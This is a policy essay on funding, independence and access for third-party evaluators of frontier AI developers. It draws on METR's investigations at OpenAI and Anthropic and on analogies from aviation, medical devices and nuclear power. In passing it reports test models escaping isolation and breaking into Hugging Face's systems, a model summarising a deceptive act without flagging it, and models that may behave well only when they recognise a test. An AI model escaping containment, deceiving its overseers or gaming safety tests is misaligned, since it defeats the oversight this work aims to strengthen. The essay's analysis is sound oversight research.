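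Gujarat's engineers could recheck a factory by returning with the same instruments and comparing their reading with a legal limit. Rechecking an AI evaluation is harder because most AI risks have no agreed limit, and the developer may have changed its model within the ten days. But a stored copy of a model does not vary from day to day as a factory's emissions do. If the law or the contract required the developer to keep the exact version and give a second evaluator the same access, that evaluator could repeat the tests more precisely than any pollution inspector.

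Access is the biggest difference. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure, whereas an AI developer can usually end an evaluation programme without penalty. Suppose the evaluator in the example takes no fee, but donors give it $2 million a year because it can examine unreleased models. If an honest report would make the developer withdraw access, the evaluator could still lose $8 million over four years. Changing who pays would not remove this pressure, because the developer would still decide who gets access. The fund or agency that picks the evaluator also needs a contractual or legal right to secure access for it.

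Evaluators do not always give in. METR published its unwelcome estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving even though it wanted to keep working there. Still, a public system should not rely on every evaluator being willing to take that risk.

Some precautions against leaks could make the dependence worse. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies and evaluators discussed a rule in October 2026 that would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Developers have good reason to fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. But the rule could leave an evaluator that had several clients with only one, the worst case in the worked example. Applying the rule to individual employees, while letting their organisation send other people to rival companies, would protect most of the secrets and do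 less harm to the evaluator's independence.

### Other ways to pay

Each alternative to the auditee-pays model moves control of the money to someone with interests of their own.

| Payment model | Who controls the money? | Remaining bias | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer, with disclosure | The developer | The evaluator wants the next contract | Bond ratings since the 1970s |
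| Pooled industry fund | An independent administrator, while companies keep contributing | Leniency towards the industry as a whole | The AI Safety Fund |
| Compulsory levy | A public agency or oversight body | Industry lobbying over the rate and the rules | Fees from listed companies that fund the US audit oversight board |
| Public budget | Legislators and ministers | Political pressure and budget cuts | The UK AI Security Institute |
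| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors' priorities, investments and social ties | METR |
| Payment by insurers | Insurers | Neglect of losses that no policy covers | The fire insurers who set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories |
| State assignment at a fixed fee | The state sets the fee and the company pays it | Side payments, or favouritism by officials | Gujarat since 2015 |

Disclosure is the weakest remedy because it leaves the $8 million in place. Readers learn that they should be suspicious, but not how much to adjust a result. Disclosure does make other remedies possible, since nobody can enforce a rule against conflicts that evaluators hide.

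*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a pooled fund. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was then $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would also rotate evaluators that worked with only one company and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. The contribution would grow with the industry, and a developer could not reduce it by avoiding audits, as it could with a per-audit charge.

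Companies have paid jointly for safety before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the inspection bodies known as TÜV. The AI Safety Fund combined company and philanthropic money under an outside administrator, and the Frontier Model Forum could expand it for this purpose. But the boiler owners were protecting their own property, while much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders. Companies could also benefit from a voluntary fund without paying into it, and a company that disliked the report on its systems could stop contributing.

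A levy would solve that problem by making every large developer pay. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic supports pooled or government funding in principle but pays Accenture directly, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Either source would leave some bias towards the industry as a whole. For example, if every company preferred to ignore a risk that all their models share, they might press the fund to spend elsewhere. Public members on the fund's board and philanthropic money for neglected questions would reduce that danger.

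Insurers have reason to want strict evaluators, but mainly for losses within the limits of their policies. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $20 billion. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks may be too global and interconnected for ordinary insurance, and that insurers would need clearer liability laws first.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model, since there is little evidence about most of them. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few sources of evidence, and it supports combining an evaluator chosen by a body other than the developer, a fixed and adequate fee, and rechecks of the evaluator's work. The money could come from a levy, a pooled fund, or developers paying a fee they do not negotiate.

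### The researchers' letter

Evaluators have set out their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades. They want all frontier developers to embed evaluators under at least these conditions:

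- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on their findings.
- **Variety.** Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
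- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- **Equal access.** Evaluators see the same systems and data as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Secure funding addresses the $8 million directly, but the signatories do not specify who should provide it. A four-year contract that the developer could not cancel would help at first, but the evaluator would again have to think about renewal as the contract neared its end.

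Editorial control was still in dispute weeks later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Approval rights are hard to reconcile with the letter, and new evaluators have the least reputation to rely on in a dispute.

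The forum's members have conflicts too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust a climate evaluator with similar ties to oil companies. The comparison is fair as a test of appearances, and METR's own policy is to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment less after learning of a conflict. But ties do not prove that any particular finding was wrong, and Bak-Coleman does not claim they do.

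His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, the forum's standard, which the letter's signatories cite as an example of good terms. The standard's checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not those who recently left or are hoping to join. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Random assignment would not solve this problem, because it protects the evaluating organisation's income but its employees may still want to work for the developer.

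Bak-Coleman also points to Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but allow the work to continue. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Even so, a competitor's money could tempt an evaluator to be too harsh, which would also mislead the public.

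Other fields have rules that AI evaluators could borrow. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Under a rule like the heart associations', someone who recently left OpenAI could help test its models while colleagues without such ties decided what to conclude.

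## How much evaluators must see, and what their tests can show

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still reach the wrong conclusion if it sees too little or if its test does not measure what it was meant to. The developer can fix the first problem by granting more access, but the second is a scientific problem that better contracts cannot solve.

### Six kinds of access

| Access | What it can help establish | What it cannot establish |
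|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That a product has a particular fault | That the fault is absent, or that unreleased models are safe |
| Version with fewer safeguards | That the model lacks a dangerous ability, if the evaluator tried hard to bring it out | That the safeguards on the public version work |
| Internal workings, including written reasoning | Why a model probably acted as it did | That its written reasoning is complete or truthful |
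| Training records | Whether the model saw the test questions, and what made it more capable | How the finished model will behave with customers |
| Internal documents | Whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion | That the company handed over everything relevant |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written policy | Precise quantities, or what frightened staff leave out |

One clear example proves that a fault exists, so the public interface is often enough to catch a bad product. It is much harder to prove that a product is good. Suppose an evaluator runs n independent tests and sees no failures. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from solving

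(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the model could still fail once in every 1,000. In a product with a million conversations a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. And the calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

Public products also reveal little about what a company uses internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models were consistent with a single jump in capability and an otherwise steady pace. The scores of its unreleased models showed that progress had sped up, which ruled out that interpretation.

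Documents let an evaluator check a company's reasoning as well as its conclusion. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the company's summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to provide much evidence about the overall risk. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because better evidence had appeared since the model's release. An evaluator that had only tested the model might have endorsed the conclusion without noticing that the argument for it was weak.

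### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit takes on trust.

| Level | What auditors assume | What they examine | What they could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | That much of what the company tells them is accurate | Mainly a particular system, with limited non-public information | Some faults in that system |
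| AAL-2 | Less, because they rely less on the company's statements | The company as a whole, with more non-public information | Some company-wide failures that testing one model would miss |
| AAL-3 | Less again | A wider range of systems, processes and risks | More of the ways in which a company could mislead them |
| AAL-4 | Very little | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Any deception large enough to change the conclusion |

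Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. AAL-1 assessments have typically lasted days or weeks. An AAL-2 audit would probably take months, since METR needed about 11 weeks at Anthropic to study a single question. Higher levels would presumably require auditors to be present almost continuously.

An audit's conclusions can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of them stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between.

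Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A dishonest developer could edit its logs, give auditors a better-behaved copy of the model, or train another model on computers they did not know about. To rule this out, as these levels require, auditors would need reliable ways to confirm that logs are complete, that the copy they tested is the one in use, and that they know what all the company's hardware is doing. They would also have to avoid creating new ways to steal the model. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research on these problems, and the leading companies to host early trials.

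METR acknowledged this limit after reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, saying its own practices would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, according to Fortune (2026).

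Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the investigators' agreement covered the models' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly during one week in July. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the models had done and why, but they could not tell the public whether OpenAI was likely to prevent it from happening again.

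Within this scope, OpenAI gave two METR researchers and one from Redwood a good deal of access. They talked to staff and received about 1,300 records of the models' activity, including the models' unedited reasoning. They could not question the model mainly responsible, or rerun it under different conditions to see what had caused its behaviour, because OpenAI had encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it.

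OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but it invited them back twice when gaps in the data became clear, and they spent six days there in total. The three of them could not read everything in that time. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI and had its model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had played a small part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. In one case, it summarised a deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive, though they saw no evidence that this was intentional. Checking a sample with a competitor's model would reduce the danger, but OpenAI would have to let that model read its records.

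OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions marked in their report. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not vouch for it.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail. The investigation was better than having a company report on its own accident without outside help, but OpenAI chose the questions and supplied both the evidence and the main tool for analysing it.

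### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project ran from mid-August to late October, and Anthropic did not give METR employee-level access until October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic shared much of what an outsider would want to see. According to extracts reproduced by thezvi, this included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trained its models, figures on computing power, internal surveys, and data on how much code its staff and AI agents produced. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld a few pieces of relevant information.

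METR's most precise public figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

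The training records were especially useful for working out the cause of the speed-up. METR could see Anthropic's figures for computing power and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain why the models were improving faster. The evidence that AI was responsible was weaker, because it rested partly on employees' estimates of how much AI helped them, which METR found hard to interpret. METR concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the current speed-up, but that other causes had likely played a large part in late 2025.

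METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

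Redactions on this scale were unusual. After a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive, and that helping others go faster would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another group of experts might have read it differently. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's interpretation without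 Anthropic having to publish anything more.

METR also disagreed with how Anthropic had described the acceleration in its August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

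The public statement was therefore defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A small difference in wording can matter a lot when a safety policy ties new duties to a threshold, and only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed this one.

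### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

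Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang did not publicly link her dismissal to contact with evaluators, but she warned that remaining staff would now be afraid to work closely with outside safety groups.

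OpenAI's research leaders gave a quite different account in a statement published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the letter that outside assessors should work inside the company. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared.

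Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss an employee who gives away secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator. But if employees do not know what they may share, the cautious ones will say less than the rules allow. Written rules would protect both staff and the company. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, and evaluators could also interview enough people that no single source stood out.

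### The case against deep access

The information that best explains a risk is often what a competitor or thief would most want. Evaluators given deep access could carry secrets to a rival, and that access also gives hackers another place to attack.

METR's own experience supports this objection. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole a key to public AI models from a researcher's personal server, after a fault in a hastily built program had switched off the login without warning. Over three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of free credits from a developer. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use so much computing power and the key had no spending limit.

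In May, hackers repeatedly probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff, possibly to gain access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left some sensitive model outputs accessible to anyone who found a bug in one of its public tools. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no evidence that the hackers had seen the data. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public tools from its internal systems. Even so, an organisation with fewer than 50 staff will struggle to match the security of the companies it evaluates.

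One way to protect a company's secrets is to have evaluators work on its own computers. The six METR employees at Anthropic use the company's computers and offices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can see roughly what its risk assessment teams see, but not customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of its models. If they take little data back to METR, a break-in there exposes less. But a company can more easily watch what evaluators look at when they use its computers.

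Anthropic is also setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact secrets from their work, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. The highest tier, which METR has, adds access similar to an employee's.

Trusting proven evaluators with more is reasonable, but SecureBio is experienced and is still in the lowest tier, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Sensitive data can justify limits on what an evaluator sees, but not a veto over unfavourable conclusions that reveal no secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable, and a veto makes that harder.

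Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could instead show its most sensitive records to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse records too sensitive to share and give the auditors only the result. The auditors would then have to trust the AI, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a redacted version. A regulator able to read all of METR's 100 pages could judge whether Anthropic had removed more than it needed to.

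### Why a good score can mislead

Even with complete access, evaluators would still find their tests hard to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the OpenAI investigation, considers the science of AI loss of control nascent at best. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

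Many tests poorly predict what happens in ordinary use. METR estimated that a Claude model could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic researchers quoted on the website Ftrain compared that estimate with records from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, where the model worked for less than about 42 minutes at a stretch in 99.9% of cases. The researchers noted that the figures are not directly comparable, because one measures how long a task would take a person and the other how long the model runs. METR's tests also involve no user interruptions or real-world consequences. It would therefore be wrong to treat five hours as typical of what customers let the model do alone, or 42 minutes as the limit of what it can do.

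Tests of good behaviour can be wrong in a more dangerous way, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. If it does, repeating the test 10,000 times will make the result look more certain without making it more accurate. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they also need to compare their predictions with how models later behave in use. Otherwise they cannot know which tests should influence a decision.

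Models may also have seen the questions. Suppose that a model can really answer 60% of a test's questions, but 30% of them leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score will be

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%

An evaluator who also tested the model on a second set of equally difficult, unpublished questions would see it score 60% and could work out that something was wrong. Without the second set, the 12 extra points would look like ability. A leak would make the model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests.

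A measure can also lose its value without any leak if developers aim for it. This is often called Goodhart's law. A developer might train its model on questions similar to those in a safety test, and so teach it to pass without making it safer in other situations. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether this has happened with the alignment tests whose results companies report.

Choosing among models has a similar effect. Imagine that a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which would behave safely in 80% of all possible test cases, and tests them on 500 cases. Chance will spread their scores by a couple of points either way, and the best version will typically score about 83%. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the model will look safer than it is, even though nobody cheated. On a new set of cases, it would probably score around 80%.

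### Who keeps the questions

A test that influences important decisions therefore has to stay partly secret to remain useful to the public, and someone trustworthy has to safeguard the questions.

If a developer could submit a new version every day and see the score each time, it could learn to do well on a test even if the questions were secret. Whoever keeps the questions should therefore limit attempts and report scores in less detail to developers that are still adjusting their models. The same rules should also apply to every developer.

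Testing can expose the test questions. Most frontier models run on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send its questions there, and the developer could save them. The evaluator could accept the developer's promise not to save them, or it could run the model on its own computers, but then the developer would have to trust the evaluator to protect the model from theft. AVERI's pilot with Google DeepMind, which hid the test prompts from the company, suggests a way to avoid relying entirely on either side's promises.

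Secrecy also weakens the science, because outsiders can't find wrong answers or ambiguous questions in a test they can't read. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, and the same concern applies to opaque tests. A test's keeper could publish its methods and some sample questions, let a second organisation inspect the full set, and release old questions after replacing them. If the keeper replaced a third of the original questions each year, critics could check all of them within three years.

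The organization that keeps the test questions should have no financial interest in anyone's score. A developer would be a poor choice. So would a company that sells training data to developers, because material resembling the test would be its most valuable product. A nonprofit or public institute would be better, provided it had steady funding and good security. It would also need a plan for handing over the questions if it closed, because without them later results might not be comparable with those from earlier years.

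## Which tasks governments can hand to private bodies

A public institute could keep the questions for a safety test and hire a private laboratory to run the test. Governments can divide most other evaluation work in a similar way. A government that does all the testing itself may lack the experts to keep up with new models, but if it leaves testing to others, it may lose the knowledge it needs to judge their work.

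### The limits of public staff

Investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, according to *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). If six developers each release four important models a year, and a government tests every model for four threats, it must run 96 tests a year. If each test occupies 12 people for a month, the government needs 96 full-time staff to run the tests, and more to improve them. The UK's AI Security Institute would have to assign almost all its technical staff to this work, and its much smaller American counterpart could not do it.

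Hiring more people is difficult because AI companies pay far more. The highest salary on the general US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, when leading developers were advertising research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. Britain has tried harder to compete, and the institute has offered its most senior technical recruits up to £145,000, about half of it a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary.

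Governments face obstacles other than pay. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out that governments are cautious with taxpayers' money and that bureaucracy slows the building of specialist teams. Keeping people can also be hard. The US centre lost two directors within months in 2026.

Delegation reduces the number of staff a government needs, but officials who only read other people's reports get little practice at spotting a bad test. Stein and colleagues therefore want public institutes to carry out some audits themselves. They found that regulators in several industries, including aviation and healthcare, first built up knowledge through continued access to companies' information. That knowledge helped them write more standardised guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work.

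### Boeing and the FAA

An American airliner cannot enter service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. For more than 50 years the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work, because they know the aircraft best. Under a programme created in 2005, the FAA authorises companies to run units of employees who check designs against its rules. Boeing paid the people in its unit, but they were supposed to represent the FAA.

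*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of what went wrong. The FAA was meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and stay directly involved in new or safety-critical designs. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

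The delegated work included the plans that covered MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. After faulty sensor readings, it repeatedly forced down the noses of two aircraft, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not recover, and the crashes killed 346 people. The DOT Office of Inspector General, the US transport department's watchdog, found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

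In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the company's representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some raised safety concerns within Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, because no rule required them to. A whistleblower described a similar conflict to the Senate Commerce Committee, saying he had to test General Electric's engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass.

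The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff for some 1,500 company representatives. Only 24 of the staff were engineers, so each had more than 60 representatives to watch. An earlier audit of the whole programme found that the FAA's oversight often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems. More engineers would not have solved everything. The House committee also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

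An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary warned against attempts to "systematically dismantle" the delegation system, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were approving most of their own certification work. That record is a good reason not to abolish delegation, but it mostly reflects designs that engineers had understood for decades. MCAS was new, and a frontier AI model is more like MCAS in this respect than like a familiar wing or engine.

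Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with a law that required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems, gave the agency more control over who could act on its behalf, and raised the penalties for pressuring those people. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 report by an expert panel that the law created, found that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate against representatives through decisions about salaries and the order of layoffs.

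In January 2024, while the panel was at work, the cover over an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing fault, whereas MCAS was a design fault, but both raised similar doubts about the FAA's supervision. That October the inspector general found that the FAA could not tell from its compliance system whether Boeing was repeating the same violations. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported that the FAA also had no criteria for returning powers it had taken away from the company.

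One such power was issuing the airworthiness certificate that each aircraft needs when it leaves the factory. The FAA withdrew this power from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months of comparable findings from the two about production quality, the FAA returned the power to Boeing for all aircraft of both types in July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

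A government could test an AI evaluator in the same way before trusting it to work alone. The comparison would be more convincing if the developer did not know in advance who would check which model. It would work only for fairly common faults, not rare disasters.

### PIP breast implants

Boeing's representatives worked for the company they were checking, but outside certifiers can fail too. In the European Union, makers of medical devices hire private certifiers, called notified bodies, which national governments designate. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, for its breast implants. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design documents and approved PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the design. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for medical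 use.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. It did not test finished implants or examine the company's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

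In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the law at the time did not generally require medical-device certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A certifier could therefore do what the rules generally required and still miss a fraud in the product itself. National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the case, had nevertheless been negligent.

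The EU tightened supervision of medical device certifiers in 2013 and then replaced the law with a stricter one, which has applied since May 2021. Certifiers must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test product samples. National authorities and EU experts also jointly assess certifiers before a government designates them. But the new requirements left too few certifiers for the work, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices, in some cases until the end of 2028. A government that suddenly raised its standards for AI evaluators could create a similar backlog.

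An AI auditor could easily repeat TÜV Rheinland's mistake by confirming that a developer has a rule requiring safety tests, without checking whether the developer tested the model it released.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

Private checking has worked better in American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, it sends a team, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant, watch its operators and rate its performance. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others.

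Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The institute deserves only part of the credit, because the government also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. The institute has also missed serious problems. Neither it nor the government regulator noticed that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found the damage in 2002.

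Several conditions helped this system work. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and federal law makes every reactor's owner contribute to compensation if the damage from a serious accident exceeds that plant's own insurance. The companies also insure their plants jointly, and the insurer considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. For many years, most of the companies had regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing their methods.

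They also had a regulator that could shut them down. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the company's board a severe report on its management, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the government had shown it would act.

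AI developers also depend somewhat on one another's safety, since a disaster caused by one company could bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete for the same customers, do not insure one another, and face no American regulator that can routinely close an unsafe project. The Frontier Model Forum could organise similar inspections, but under these conditions a company could ignore a bad review.

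### Two frameworks for dividing the work

Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in nine auditing systems, most of them American, in fields from aviation to accounting. They divide each audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it, so a government can keep one part and delegate another. They then propose three steps for choosing who does each part:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, claims are expensive to verify, or the auditor needs sensitive information. Critical audits call for public staff or auditors the government appoints.
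2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. Private auditors have a stronger case when there are many audits to do and little of the information is sensitive.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers. The choices are a public body, an auditor appointed by the government, one selected by the company, or the company's own staff.

For frontier AI, they therefore recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model. Private firms could check governance and security under public supervision, and run simpler tests that need only a model's answers.

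They also estimate that the government would need 600 to 900 people. They took the number of FAA staff who did comparable work in aviation, about 1,800, and adjusted it to the size of the American AI industry in 2024. They call the estimate rough, and the size of an industry is a poor guide to how many audits it needs. Even so, hundreds of public evaluators would be far more than the United States has now.

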